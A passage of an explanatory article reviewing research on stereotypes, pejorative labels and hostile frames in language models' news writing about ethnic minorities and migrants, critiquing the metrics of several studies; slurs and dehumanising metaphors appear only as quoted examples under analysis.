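# Stereotypes and Pejorative Labels in Language Models' News Writing About Ethnic Minorities and Migrants

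## What counts as a slur, a loaded label, a stereotype or a hostile frame

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model adapted to follow requests. People now use these programs to draft news articles, headlines and summaries, including ones about ethnic minorities and migrants. Researchers have studied whether these texts insult or stereotype the people in them, especially when nobody has provoked the model into it. Their findings depend a good deal on what they count, because a text without insulting words can still make readers think worse of a whole group.

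A language model learns to write news stories in stages. First, its developer has it repeatedly predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of existing text, adjusting it slightly each time to make the right word more likely. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict, without being taught what a migrant is. If "migrants" often appears near "crisis" in the training text, the model learns that pattern too. Annick Backelandt points out in the blog essay *Xenophobic bias in Large Language Models* that popular training collections such as Common Crawl consist mainly of text from the internet, where English-language and Western sources dominate.

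In preference training, the next stage, people rate the model's answers or write rules for rating them, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score better. This is one reason chatbots seldom produce outright insults unprompted. An ordinary request, such as "Write 400 words on the new asylum centre", asks for a text on a subject without asking for hostility or trying to get round the model's safeguards. "Write it the way an angry nationalist would" is not ordinary, because it asks for hostility.

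### Slurs, labels, stereotypes and frames

A slur is a word whose accepted use is to insult a group, such as "wetbacks", an American insult for Mexican migrants, in "Deputies caught nine wetbacks near the river." A pejorative label is a name for a group that carries a negative judgement, whether or not it is a slur, such as "illegals" in "Illegals fill city shelters." Hardly anyone would defend "wetbacks" as description, but many people defend "illegals", so a count of pejorative labels depends on the politics of whoever draws up the list.

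A stereotype is a trait, role or fate attached to people because of the group they belong to. A sentence can stereotype people without using a rude word, as in "The family, like most Roma, will move on when the work runs out." The trait can also be a compliment, as when a newspaper describes every Vietnamese shopkeeper as tireless.

Frames are harder to identify. A frame is the selection and emphasis that convey to readers what a story is about, who caused the problem and what should be done. The headline "Residents demand more police as third asylum hostel opens" presents the story as one about safety, with the hostel as the problem and police as the solution, even though every fact in it may be true and it attributes no trait to anyone. A reporter could have described the same event by leading with the families moving out of tents and into the hostel.

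One way to tell these apart is to try editing the sentence. Replacing "illegals" with "people without legal status" removes the label, but changing a noun won't fix the hostel headline. For the same reason, a list of banned words will catch slurs and the labels it includes but miss nearly everything else. It will also flag a story that only quotes a politician's insult.

Explicit stereotyping is stated in the text, as in the sentence about the Roma family. Implicit stereotyping shows in associations, omissions or patterns across many texts, so even a careful reader of a single text can miss it. A hundred stories about poor Somali families might stereotype Somalis even if no single story does. One simple measure of such patterns is lift, which is the share of texts about a group that show a trait divided by the share of all texts that show it. If poverty appears in 30 percent of stories about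 Somalis and in 10 percent of all stories, the lift is 3. In a dozen stories, that could easily be chance, so researchers call an association over-represented only when the pairing occurs significantly more often than the trait's overall frequency predicts.

### Hostility to foreigners and hostility to races

Backelandt mainly argues that xenophobia in language models deserves attention as a separate bias, and that researchers overlook it when they treat it as a kind of racial bias. She defines racism as ranking people by supposed race, and xenophobia as setting a civic in-group against outsiders, who may be migrants, refugees or citizens whose parents came from elsewhere. The two often occur together, but a migrant can face hostility from people who see no racial difference, and someone can suffer racism without anyone doubting their citizenship. "Immigrants are like animals", one of the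 metaphors she reports from model output, doesn't mention race, so a model that writes such things could pass a test that only compares how it treats Black and white characters.

Backelandt gives a hypothetical example involving translation. An Iranian refugee mentions both political danger and economic hardship in her asylum testimony. A model translating it emphasizes the hardship, in line with the trope of the economic migrant, and an official starts to doubt her. The example illustrates how the trope could distort a translation, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

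In practice, a word about legal status can also imply race, so a researcher needs to look for both meanings. Kwan, in *Words Matter* (2021), cites the philosopher José Mendoza's argument that "illegality" has long worked in the United States as a marker of non-whiteness, attached to whole Latino and Asian communities. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, warned staff in a 2012 memo against letting "illegal immigrants" stand in for one nationality or ethnic group, according to the journalism site Poynter (2012).

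### Floods, vermin and armies

Dehumanising metaphors fall between labels and frames. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, sort those common in talk about immigration into seven families: animals (flocks, swarms), vermin (infesting a country), parasites (leeches, freeloaders), physical pressure (a country bursting), water (floods, tides, waves), commodities (a cheap source of labour) and war (an invading army). Each implies a remedy. Describing migrants as water makes the country a leaking container, so strengthening its walls seems sensible, while describing them as vermin makes extermination thinkable.

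The Associated Press also asked its writers in 2021 to avoid imagery of war or natural disaster, and listed "onslaught, tidal wave, flood, inundation, surge, invasion, army, march" among the words to drop.

Still, a water metaphor alone is weak evidence of hostility. "Waves of immigration" is so conventional that writers use it without noticing, and Mendelsohn and Budak cite earlier work in which authors who favoured immigration also used water imagery. People also disagree about which sentences count. When the two researchers each labelled 80 tweets, their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Among the paid annotators who labelled 1,600 tweets, it was 0.32. The percentage of a model's articles reported to use dehumanising metaphor therefore depends partly on who labels them.

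Mendelsohn and Budak review experiments on readers that had conflicting results. In some, animal metaphors raised support for restricting immigration and water metaphors raised support for a border wall. In others, comparisons with animals and with war lowered support for anti-immigration policies because people noticed the extreme metaphor and recoiled. These results leave open the possibility that readers are least resistant to milder, more familiar metaphors, which are the ones a chatbot is most likely to produce.

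### "Illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized"

The longest dispute over labels concerns people who live in the United States without permission. In April 2013, AP stopped approving "illegal immigrant". *‘Illegal immigrant’ no more* (Colford, 2013) prints in full the new entry, under which writers were to "use illegal only to refer to an action, not a person". They could still write that someone lived in a country illegally. AP also ruled out "illegal alien", "illegals" and "undocumented" except in direct quotations. It rejected "undocumented" because a person may have plenty of documents but lack the ones required for legal residence. Kathleen Carroll, then AP's executive editor, presented the change as part of a wider effort to get rid of labels, which had also led AP to prefer "diagnosed with schizophrenia" to "schizophrenic".

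Critics of "illegal" say that it applies a word for an act to a whole person. Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes, in *“Illegal,” “Undocumented,” or “Unauthorized”* (2013), collected statements from both sides of the debate. The journalist and campaigner Jose Antonio Vargas said that "illegal immigrant" "dehumanizes and marginalizes the people it seeks to describe", and a member of the New York Times editorial board compared the word to "a stain that cannot wash out". Kwan adds that "illegal" suggests criminality in every case, although overstaying a visa is a civil offence and not a crime. Kwan also argues that the word makes immigration status sound final when it can change.

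Defenders answer that the alternatives hide the breach of law. AP took this view six months before the change. Its deputy managing editor, Tom Kent, wrote in a memo quoted by Poynter that "undocumented" and "unauthorized" can make illegal presence look like "a matter of minor paperwork"; many of the people concerned hold a passport and even an American driver's licence but lack the right to be in the country. The US Department of Homeland Security made the point more rudely in August 2025, suggesting that people who say "undocumented" would soon be calling burglars "undocumented houseguests", the Latin Times reported.

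Merolla and colleagues quote an editorial in The Washington Times, a conservative daily, which complained that "undocumented immigrant" "purposefully removes a stigma that should rightly remain". The newspaper thus agreed with critics that "illegal immigrant" stigmatises people, but thought the stigma was deserved. Kent instead defended the phrase as accurate, and someone who agrees with him will not accept that it is a pejorative label.

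Many demographers use "unauthorized", which has drawn less criticism, though Kwan doubts that it is neutral. The word leaves unclear whether the authority only has the power to exclude people or also has the right to. From the left, Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* dismisses much of the argument over labels as etiquette. Its complaint is about the frame, which a different label would not change. It argues that AP's editors look for the politest label and never ask whether anyone should police borders at all.

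Newsrooms still differed after AP's decision. The Columbia Journalism Review's survey *‘Illegal,’ ‘undocumented,’ or something else?* (2014) found that USA Today permitted "undocumented" against AP's advice, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal still preferred "illegal immigrant", and AP's own copy occasionally broke its rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the head of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement ordered staff to go back to writing "alien" instead of "noncitizen", the term the agency had adopted in 2021. A chatbot that keeps the word "alien" when summarising one of the agency's press releases may therefore be following its source. Whether that counts as a fault depends on whether the word is in quotation marks and which style rules the reader applies.

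### Do the words change opinion?

Both camps assume that the choice of label affects opinion. Merolla and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 2,188 Americans in November 2007. Respondents were randomly assigned to read about "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized" immigrants and then gave their views on policy. The researchers call this choice an equivalency frame because the three terms refer to the same people. They also varied an issue frame, which is wording that draws attention to one side of a question. Some respondents were asked about giving immigrants "amnesty" and others about giving them "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens".

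The labels made almost no difference to support for legalisation. On a scale from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly for), average support was −0.35 with "illegal", −0.39 with "undocumented" and −0.36 with "unauthorized", according to The Journalist's Resource's *“Illegal,” “undocumented,” “unauthorized”*. The policy wording mattered far more, with support at −0.70 when the question said "amnesty" and −0.04 when it said "opportunity". For the DREAM Act, a bill to legalise young people who had gone on to college or the military, mentioning that they "came to the U.S. as young children" raised support from 0.07 to 0.41.

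The one exception was first-generation immigrants. Those who read "illegal" were about 10 percentage points more likely to take the most generous position on the DREAM Act than those who read "undocumented". They seem to have reacted against the word "illegal".

The contrast between labels and issue frames is real, but the test did not compare them quite evenly. "Amnesty" and "an opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" may seem to respondents like two different policies, since the second leaves room for conditions, and part of the gap may reflect real differences of opinion about those policies. The label treatment was also weak, since it changed only one adjective in one survey question. Newspapers hardly used "undocumented" in 2007, so the word may have meant little to respondents, as Merolla and colleagues suggest.

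AP's ban let the economist Milena Djourelova study the effects of greater exposure to a change in wording. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023), she combined the timing of the ban with differences in how heavily local media relied on AP copy. Support for restrictive policies fell after the ban in places where local media relied more on AP. The effect was small. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on AP was associated with a drop of 0.8 percentage points in support for more border security, about 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Opinions on health care and gay marriage did not change, which is evidence against a general shift in opinion in those places.

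This is more consistent with the survey than it first appears. AP's writers complied with the ban largely by omitting direct references to legal status, while the amount and tone of their coverage otherwise stayed the same. Readers therefore saw fewer reminders of illegality as well as different wording, which is closer to a change of frame than to a change of adjectives.

### Human news as a yardstick

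Researchers often judge generated news by comparing it with human-written text on the same subject. The comparison shows whether a model does better or worse than journalists, but not whether its text is fair, because journalists can also use stereotypes and loaded labels.

Merolla and colleagues counted the labels used by four American newspapers and three cable news channels from 2007 to 2011, before the AP change. Of the stories about immigrants without legal status, 96 percent used "illegal" and 3 percent used "undocumented". The Washington Post used "illegal" least, at 89 percent. A model that always wrote "illegal immigrant" would look normal compared with those stories but hostile compared with AP copy from a few years later.

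Negative metaphors also appear in news outlets across the political spectrum. Define American's *The First 100 Days of the Biden Administration* (2021) counted negative terms, such as "surge", "wave" and "flood", in border coverage by 12 American news organisations. Fox News had the highest share, with CNN close behind, and the New York Times ranked first among the eight newspapers. Define American, an advocacy group, had campaigned against such language and chose the terms itself, but the ranking does not favour its presumed allies.

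In Europe, the choice between "migrant" and "refugee" matters because a refugee under the 1951 convention has fled persecution and can claim protection, while "migrant" suggests someone looking for a better life. Wildemann, Niederée and Elejalde (2023), in *Migration Reframed?*, followed the Twitter posts of 565 news outlets in five European countries, and readers' replies, for a year from September 2021. When Ukrainians began to flee the Russian invasion, the discussion shifted from "migrant" to "refugee", often with phrases such as "real refugees". That phrase is favourable to Ukrainians but implies that the Syrians and Afghans who came before them were not real refugees. A stereotype detector that measured only how a text describes Ukrainians would classify the phrase as praise.

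The largest study of implicit patterns in human news comes from Germany. In the University of Mannheim's *News With Side Effects* (2025), Philipp Müller and Rainer Freudenthaler describe how the team they led analysed 697,913 articles that ten national outlets, from the left-wing taz to the tabloid Bild, published online between April 2017 and April 2018. The team examined how closely the outlets linked people of various nationalities with fear and with admiration.

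For the explicit measure, the researchers scored sentences that named a group. "The two Poles were arrested" counts towards fear, and "I am a proud Moroccan" counts towards admiration. The implicit measure uses the whole collection. A program turns every word into a list of 200 numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it, so words used near similar words get similar lists. The researchers then took a group name's average similarity to a set of admiration words, subtracted its average similarity to a set of fear words, and divided the result by the spread of those similarities. A group can score badly on this measure even if its name never appears in the same sentence as a fear word. Müller explains that if articles often link poverty with fear and often describe a group as poor, readers may learn to connect the group with fear.

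People from poorer and culturally more distant countries fared worse on both measures. Groups from countries with a larger Muslim population, and groups with many refugees in Germany, fared worse on the implicit measure but not on the explicit one. Müller takes this to mean that newsrooms have some idea of how they should write about these groups, but that subtler forms of stigma still appear in their coverage.

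That reading is plausible, though the team measured articles, not what journalists were thinking. The explicit measure treated "assassinated" and "worried" as negative, so it could give a group a worse score for being the victim of violence. The implicit measure gives each group a single score for the entire collection, so nobody can trace the score to a particular article. The researchers judged it impractical to have people check these scores, because the checkers would have had to read all 697,913 articles. "Groups linked with Islam" means nationalities from countries with many Muslims, not Muslims as such.

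In a follow-up experiment, more than 2,000 people read real articles from the collection that explicitly linked Turks or Greeks with fear or admiration. The team chose those two groups because they play little part in the current migration debate and most Germans presumably have settled views of them. Reading a handful of articles still changed how participants rated the groups, which Müller had not expected. In the interview, he did not say how large the change was. The experiment used only articles with explicit associations, so it did not test whether implicit ones, the kind that set Muslim and refugee groups apart in the German press, affect readers in the same way.

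## Comparing generated articles with the published originals

Researchers can compare a model's news writing directly with human journalism by giving the model the headline of a published article and having it write its own version. Fang, Che and colleagues (2023) did this with 8,629 articles and seven language models in *Bias of AI-Generated Content*, which the journal Scientific Reports published in March 2024. They concluded that every model discriminated against Black people. They did find differences between the generated articles and the originals, but some of their main figures would look much the same if the models had no prejudice.

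### From headline to article

The collection contains 4,860 articles from the New York Times, published between December 2022 and April 2023, and 3,769 from Reuters, all from April 2023. Fang and colleagues chose these outlets because they are rated highly for accuracy and fairness, while accepting that completely unbiased news may not exist. They chose the dates so that the models could not have been trained on the articles. Most of the collection has little to do with minorities or migrants. A quarter of it is Reuters business and finance news, and another sixth is sport. About one article in ten comes from the US and world news sections.

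The seven models were Grover, built to generate news, and GPT-2, both from 2019; two sizes of GPT-3, curie and davinci, from 2020; ChatGPT and a Cohere model, from 2022; and Meta's LLaMA-7B, from 2023. The prompt was an ordinary request for a news article with a given headline, such as "Argentina Wins the 2022 World Cup, Defeating France". Grover received only the headline. The generated articles were much shorter than the originals, which averaged 675 words. ChatGPT's averaged 292 words and LLaMA-7B's 208.

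The researchers also gave ChatGPT deliberately biased prompts. It refused most of them, but the articles it did write were more biased than its usual ones.

### Counting words about each group

At the word level, the study counts words connected with White, Black or Asian people. "White", "black" and "Asian" count only before an occupation or a gendered noun, so "black teacher" counts but "black ball" does not. This rule also excludes "Black voters" and "African American". The other race-related words are names, such as "Donald Trump", which counts as White-related. To collect them, the researchers used a Google program to find people in the articles who have Wikipedia pages, then read the pages and assigned each person a race, which produced 27,453 names.

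The measure probably depends mostly on which well-known people an article names. An asylum seeker without a Wikipedia page would not be counted unless the article called her something like "an Asian woman". Neither migrants nor Latinos have a category, and omitting Latinos is a serious gap in a study of American news.

For each article, the researchers calculate every group's share of the race-related words:

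f(v) = words for group v ÷ words for all three groups

If f is the share in the generated article and f′ the share in the original, the distance between the two articles is the largest gap for any group:

W = max |f(v) − f′(v)|

This is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, for three groups. It equals the smallest share of words that would have to switch groups for the two articles to match. A model's score is the average over all N pairs of articles, (1/N) × ΣW. Fang and colleagues drop a pair if either article has no race-related words, which left 3,738 pairs for ChatGPT, fewer than half.

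Suppose an original article has ten race-related words, of which six refer to White people, three to Black people and one to Asian people. The model's version has five, of which four refer to White people and one to Black people. The White share rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the Black share falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the Asian share falls from 0.1 to 0. The largest change is 0.2, so W is 0.2.

Now suppose the model writes a second article from the same headline, with two White words, two Black and one Asian. The shares are now 0.4 White, 0.4 Black and 0.2 Asian. W is again 0.2, although the Black share has risen. Each group's gains and losses cancel out across the two articles, so together they favour no group. The average W is still 0.2, which Fang and colleagues would report as racial bias.

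The table gives the study's main results on race. The third column shows the average signed change, in percentage points, in the Black share of race-related words. The last three columns show percentages of only those articles whose originals mentioned Black people.

| Model | Average word distance | Change in Black share | Black share fell | Sentiment lower | Toxicity higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
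| Grover | 0.3740 | −11.74 | 81.30% | 46.14% | 41.08% |
| GPT-2 | 0.4025 | −1.97 | 71.94% | 46.93% | 56.50% |
| GPT-3 curie | 0.2655 | −4.13 | 65.61% | 44.36% | 39.04% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.2439 | −2.27 | 60.94% | 43.02% | 39.53% |
| ChatGPT | 0.2331 | −1.93 | 62.10% | 39.22% | 32.91% |
| Cohere | 0.2668 | −2.68 | 65.50% | 48.85% | 45.43% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.2913 | −2.80 | 65.16% | 45.55% | 34.61% |

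GPT-2 has the largest distance but the second-smallest fall in the Black share. Grover's distance is slightly smaller, but its Black share fell six times as much. Ranking the models by distance would make GPT-2 look the most racially biased, even though the differences between its articles and the originals mostly had no consistent direction.

### How much of the distance is chance?

Two writers with identical habits will still name different people, and the distance counts every such difference. In an extreme example with invented numbers, each article names exactly one person, who has a 70 percent chance of being White, a 20 percent chance of being Black and a 10 percent chance of being Asian. The reporter and the model both follow these odds independently. They choose people of different races 46 percent of the time, and W is 1 each time they do. The average distance is therefore 0.46,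 which is higher than any model's in the study, even though this model has no bias.

Real articles are less random than this, because the headline often determines who the main person is and most articles name more than one person. But shorter articles contain fewer names, so their shares vary more by chance, and every model in the study wrote shorter articles than the reporters did.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) analysed a closely related problem in measures of how much a program's accuracy varies between groups of people. They proved that an average of absolute differences comes out too high when the underlying figures are noisy, because errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. In one of their examples, on a standard set of income data, the gaps between groups looked statistically significant until they corrected for this. They also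 showed that the usual margins of error don't help, because they are centred on the inflated figure. The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's distance of 0.2331. Its narrow confidence interval, from 0.2236 to 0.2426, doesn't show how much of that distance is noise.

Fang and colleagues don't report the distance between two articles a model generated from the same headline, or between Reuters and New York Times reports of the same event. Either comparison could have given an estimate of the noise. Without such a baseline, the distance between the generated articles and the originals shows little more than that they name a different mix of people.

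The column headed "Black share fell" has a different problem, because it covers only originals that mentioned Black people. In 62.10 percent of the relevant ChatGPT articles, the Black share of race-related words was lower than in the original, and the researchers call these articles prejudiced. But the count leaves out originals with a Black share of zero, where the share could only have risen or stayed the same. In the invented example above, when the reporter names a Black person, the unprejudiced model names someone else 80 percent of the time, which is almost Grover's figure.

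The same selection inflates the size of the falls. The Black share fell by an average of 30.39 points in the 1,247 ChatGPT articles where it fell, but by 1.93 points over all 3,738 pairs. If the falling articles belong to the same set of pairs, as the definitions imply, they alone would have lowered the overall average by about 10 points, so rises in other articles must have cancelled about four-fifths of that. For Grover, rises cancelled less than two-fifths.

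The signed changes are the best evidence in the word-level analysis, because random differences in opposite directions cancel out. All seven models gave White people a larger share than the originals did and Black people a smaller one, and none of these changes is plausibly due to chance. The shift was large in Grover, a 2019 model whose White share rose by 20.07 points, and small in the others. ChatGPT's White share rose by 2.35 points, while its Asian share hardly changed.

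Fang and colleagues credit preference training for ChatGPT's good results, because davinci, which they list at the same size, did not have it. On race, the two models differ only slightly. Their margins of error overlap for both the distance and the change in the Black share, and the Black share fell in a slightly smaller percentage of davinci's articles than of ChatGPT's.

Even a real fall in mentions doesn't show that a model used pejorative labels or hostile framing. A model that leaves a Black senator out of a story about the budget makes her less visible, and doing so regularly could be a form of implicit stereotyping. But mentions would fall in the same way if a model stopped naming Black suspects in crime stories. A word count can't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't include anything the article says about the person.

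### Scoring the tone of sentences

The sentence-level analysis comes closer to the question of hostility. The researchers assigned each sentence to the group with the most related words in it and discarded ties. They then scored its sentiment with TextBlob, a free program that rates text from −1, most negative, to 1, most positive. A second program, Detoxify, rated toxicity, meaning rudeness, disrespect and profanity, from 0 to 1. If s(v) is the average sentiment of the sentences about group v in the generated article and s′(v) the average in the original, the difference between the articles is

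S = max |s(v) − s′(v)|

and the model's score is again the average over all pairs. The formula for toxicity is the same with toxicity scores in place of sentiment.

The racial sentiment scores ranged from 0.1348 for Cohere to 0.1888 for GPT-2, with ChatGPT at 0.1493. These scores are also unsigned, so a generated article that is more positive about a group than the original adds to the model's bias score. The score uses the largest gap among the groups, which raises it further.

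The study also reports how often sentences about Black people were more negative in the generated article than in the original. This happened in 39.22 percent of the 1,110 relevant ChatGPT articles, while in the other 61 percent the tone was the same or more positive. The share was below half for every model, and Cohere had the highest, at 48.85 percent. In the 435 ChatGPT articles where sentiment dropped, it dropped by an average of 0.1236. The abstract presents this kind of result as part of a pattern of discrimination, but Fang and colleagues don't give the average rise for the articles where sentiment improved, so their results can't establish that the models wrote more negatively about Black people overall.

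The generated articles might still have treated Black people worse than White people, if the tone improved for both groups but improved more for White people. Checking this would require the same percentages for White and Asian people, but the study reports them only for Black people. The tone probably improved somewhat for all groups. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) compared English news written by people and by six language models, and found more fear and disgust in the human texts and more joy in the generated ones.

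The sentiment score may also be a poor measure of bias. "Police shot the Black teacher twice" will probably score as negative because of what happened to the teacher, whatever the writer thinks of Black people. A flattering stereotype, such as "Asian engineers are brilliant with numbers", will probably score as positive. The explicit measure in the German press study had the same weakness. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single sentiment program makes their results less robust, but a second program of the same kind would also score the sad events as negative.

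The study didn't count slurs or pejorative labels separately, so its closest measure is toxicity. ChatGPT had the lowest racial toxicity difference, 0.0186 on a scale of 0 to 1. In about a third of the relevant articles, its sentences about Black people were more toxic than the reporter's, but by only 0.0208 on average. GPT-2 did worst, with more toxicity than the original in 56.50 percent of cases and an average increase of 0.0957 in those cases. ChatGPT's averages are consistent with outright abuse being rare in its articles, but they could hide a few very abusive sentences.

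### Topics

For the document-level analysis, Fang and colleagues trained a topic model with 250 topics on all the articles, both human-written and generated. A topic model is a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each article is about each topic. The team then had to decide which topics belonged to which race.

They did this by counting how many sentences on each topic they had assigned to White, Black or Asian people, or to nobody in particular. If O is the number of sentences that combine topic k with group v, and E is the number expected if topic and group were unrelated, the test is

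SR = (O − E) ÷ √(E × (1 − topic's share of all sentences) × (1 − group's share of all sentences))

A topic counts as associated with a group when its SR is above 3. For each article, the researchers divide the total proportion about Black-associated topics by the total proportion about topics associated with any of the three races. They then compare the resulting shares for the two articles using the same distance measure as before.

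The examples in the appendix make the results harder to interpret. One White-associated topic consists of words such as "Russia", "Ukraine", "Putin" and "NATO". An Asian-associated topic is about China and its leaders, and a Black-associated one is about racism, diversity and culture. A model that adds background on the war in Ukraine therefore makes its article more White-associated by this measure. The researchers also ran the test separately on each model's articles and on the human ones, so a topic could be associated with Black people in one set and with no group in the other.

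The racial distances at this level range from 0.2815 for Cohere to 0.5448 for GPT-2. The share of Black-associated topics fell in 24.23 percent of ChatGPT's articles and in 41.86 percent of LLaMA-7B's, the highest figure. These percentages are all below 50, whereas the word-level ones are all above 60. One likely reason is that the researchers didn't limit this count to originals with Black-related content, as they did at the word level. We would expect lower percentages here if that restriction had produced much of the word-level result, but the two measures also differ in other ways, and articles in which neither version touched on such topics may account for part of the difference.

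### What a headline leaves out

Fang and colleagues gave the models only a headline about an event that took place after the models were trained, so the models lacked facts that the journalists had. They nonetheless describe their study as a test of how models "present the same facts differently than human journalists". With a headline such as "Council approves migrant shelter after heated debate", the reporter knows who spoke, what the neighbours objected to and whether anyone interviewed the people who would live there. The model can invent these details, stay vague or fall back on what such stories usually contain.

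Some of the tilt towards White people could come from the models' lack of reporting notes rather than from a difference in attitude. Reporters name local officials, witnesses and experts because they have talked to them. A model without notes may name only presidents and other very famous people, most of whom are White in American and European news. One could reasonably object that a model will fill such gaps with stereotypes, which is the worry in the first place. Even so, the study measures what models invent when given almost no information. Its results may not carry over to a newsroom that gives a model a reporter's notes and asks for a draft.

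### Newer models

All seven models are obsolete. No one seems to have published a repeat of the whole comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures in the table are historical. The word-level result might look different today, because *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) found that newer models mentioned ethnicity more often in headlines than the original headlines did, and used "migrant" less.

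The closest later test of whole articles is very small. In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) hand-picked 11 published articles and had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write new ones on the same topics. Six readers, recruited from whoever was available, rated each text without knowing who had written it. They scored racial bias from −3 to 3, with 0 for a neutral text. Calling immigrants "invaders" would push an article towards −3, while quoting the people affected could raise it to 3.

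This design avoids several of the problems above because its scale separates hostile from sympathetic treatment, and because people judge how each article treats a group, which a word count cannot do. The generated articles were slightly less hostile than the published originals, scoring 0.23 points higher on average. They typically scored a full point higher than originals rated below zero and about 0.4 points lower than originals rated above zero. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi interpret this as a pull towards neutrality, which softens hostile articles but also removes minority voices from sympathetic ones.

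They may be right, and the second effect would be a loss that a search for slurs would miss. But neither shift was statistically significant, and chance produces the same pattern here as in the study by Fang and colleagues. If readers' ratings are noisy, articles chosen for their low scores will tend to score higher the next time, and high-scoring articles will tend to score lower. Eleven articles are too few to distinguish this from a real change in the writing.

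### Imitating CNN and Fox News on immigration

None of these comparisons is mainly about migrants. Nah, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied immigration directly in *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, using GPT-2, which was already old at the time. They trained it further on 500 CNN and 500 Fox News transcripts about immigration, broadcast between 2012 and 2022. They then prompted it with the single word "immigration" and generated as many texts as there were transcripts. This is closer to asking a model to imitate each network than to asking it for an ordinary article, but it tests whether a model exaggerates the slant of the news it learns from.

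Three graduate students marked whether each text showed bias against immigrants. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.80, where 1 is perfect. They found such bias in 24 percent of CNN's transcripts and 17 percent of the generated imitations, and in 33 percent of Fox's transcripts and 23 percent of the imitations. The imitations were also more positive in tone. Nah and colleagues conclude that machine-written news is not necessarily more biased than human news.

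The real transcripts were much longer than the generated texts, which gave them more chances to contain at least one biased remark. After cleaning, the CNN transcripts averaged about 2,560 words and the Fox ones about 4,670, while the generated texts averaged little more than 500. If the students judged the full texts and biased remarks occurred at random at a steady rate, a figure of 17 percent for the CNN imitations would rise to about 60 percent for imitations as long as the real transcripts. Biased remarks probably cluster, so 60 percent is too high, but it is far enough above 24 percent that the study can't show the model was less biased per word.

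The significance tests are also puzzling. Nah and colleagues report that neither gap in bias against immigrants was statistically significant, but gaps of 7 and 10 points normally would be with 500 texts in each group. The reported values are close to those expected from about 100 texts per group. The percentages are therefore safer to rely on than the tests.

The imitations differ more clearly in which ethnic groups they mention. Words for White people, which here include nationalities such as "Russian", made up 38.5 percent of the ethnic words in CNN's transcripts and 74.6 percent in the imitations. For Fox, the share rose from 36.6 to 68.9 percent. Words for Asian people fell to little over 1 percent. The shift is in the same direction as in the study by Fang and colleagues, which used a different measure and a different source of news, but it is much larger. The researchers suspect that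 White-related words come with stories about politicians debating immigration, which would mean that the imitations cover the debate more and the immigrants less.

Nah and colleagues also found fewer topics in the generated texts than in the transcripts, because the model reproduced what was common in its training text and dropped what was rare. "Illegal" was among the ten most frequent adjectives in both sets of imitations but in neither set of transcripts. In the Fox imitations, one group of topics presented illegal immigrants as a threat to national security, a frame already present in Fox's own coverage. But the Fox imitations also had a topic criticizing racism in immigration policy, which the researchers had not found as a separate topic in the transcripts.

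So the model could show less bias by the students' count while more often using a label that many people consider pejorative. The students' guidelines don't make fully clear which labels count as bias. Nah and colleagues' example of bias against immigrants blames an "immigration mess" on "these illegal aliens". Because it combines a disputed label with an accusation, it is unclear whether the label alone would have been enough. GPT-2 had no preference training, and a current chatbot might well avoid the word. The narrowing of subjects is more likely to persist in newer models, because training still begins with learning to predict common text well.

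### Starting from a summary

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, gave their models more source material. They selected 2,100 published articles that came with summaries by journalists or editors, and asked nine models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to write a 250-word article based on each summary. Every model wrote neutral, left-wing and right-wing versions, for a total of 56,700 generated articles, though only the neutral versions came from an ordinary kind of request.

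Their measure keeps its sign. A classifier, which is a program that sorts texts into categories, estimates how likely an article is to be right-wing and how likely to be left-wing, and the difference is the article's political alignment:

PA = P(right) − P(left)

The shift is the generated article's alignment score minus the original's. If a model moves one article to the left and another equally far to the right, the average shift is zero, as it should be. Subtracting the original's score also removes some of the classifier's slant if the slant affects both articles equally.

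With neutral prompts, the models trained to follow instructions generally shifted to the left, GPT-4 most of all. Models without that training stayed closer to the centre. However, the best of the language models that Trhlik and Stenetorp used as classifiers correctly labelled only 56.2 percent of test articles as left, centre or right, where guessing would get a third. Averaging over thousands of articles reduces random errors, but it wouldn't remove a bias if the classifiers tend to label articles as left-wing because of their polished chatbot style.

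The results apply only indirectly to minorities and migrants, because the corpus has no category for ethnicity or migration. Of its seven categories, only religion and LGBT subjects concern groups of people. A shift to the left is also a poor measure of stereotyping. In American politics, a left-leaning article is less likely to call migrants invaders, but it may still portray every refugee as a helpless victim.

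One published example shows that a model given a summary can still invent background. The summary described army recruiters who broke enlistment rules to meet their quotas, and it did not mention race. The reporter's article opened with a man who had come straight from a psychiatric ward to a recruiting station in Ohio. Mistral Chat, a model from the French company Mistral, received the neutral prompt. Its article opened with a year of protests over "police brutality and institutionalized racism" and presented them as the reason the army was short of recruits. That opening contains no insult and no word that Fang and colleagues would have counted as race-related, but their topic model might well have classed it as Black-associated content.

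## What models write when asked for a story about migrants

When a chatbot is asked for a story about migrants without a headline, summary or notes, it has to choose the event, the people and the angle, so the result shows what it writes about migrants by default. Several research teams have collected such texts, mostly about Spain. They report hardly any insulting words, and the one team that counted mentions of migrants' involvement in crime found none. The models wrote mainly about mass arrivals, danger and people in need of help. The researchers usually consider this stereotyping, but their methods often can't distinguish a stereotype from the subject the prompt asked for.

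### Coding texts by hand

A list of banned words can't detect a story that portrays every migrant as helpless, so these researchers read the texts themselves. They quantify what they find by coding, which means attaching labels, called codes, to pieces of text and counting the labels.

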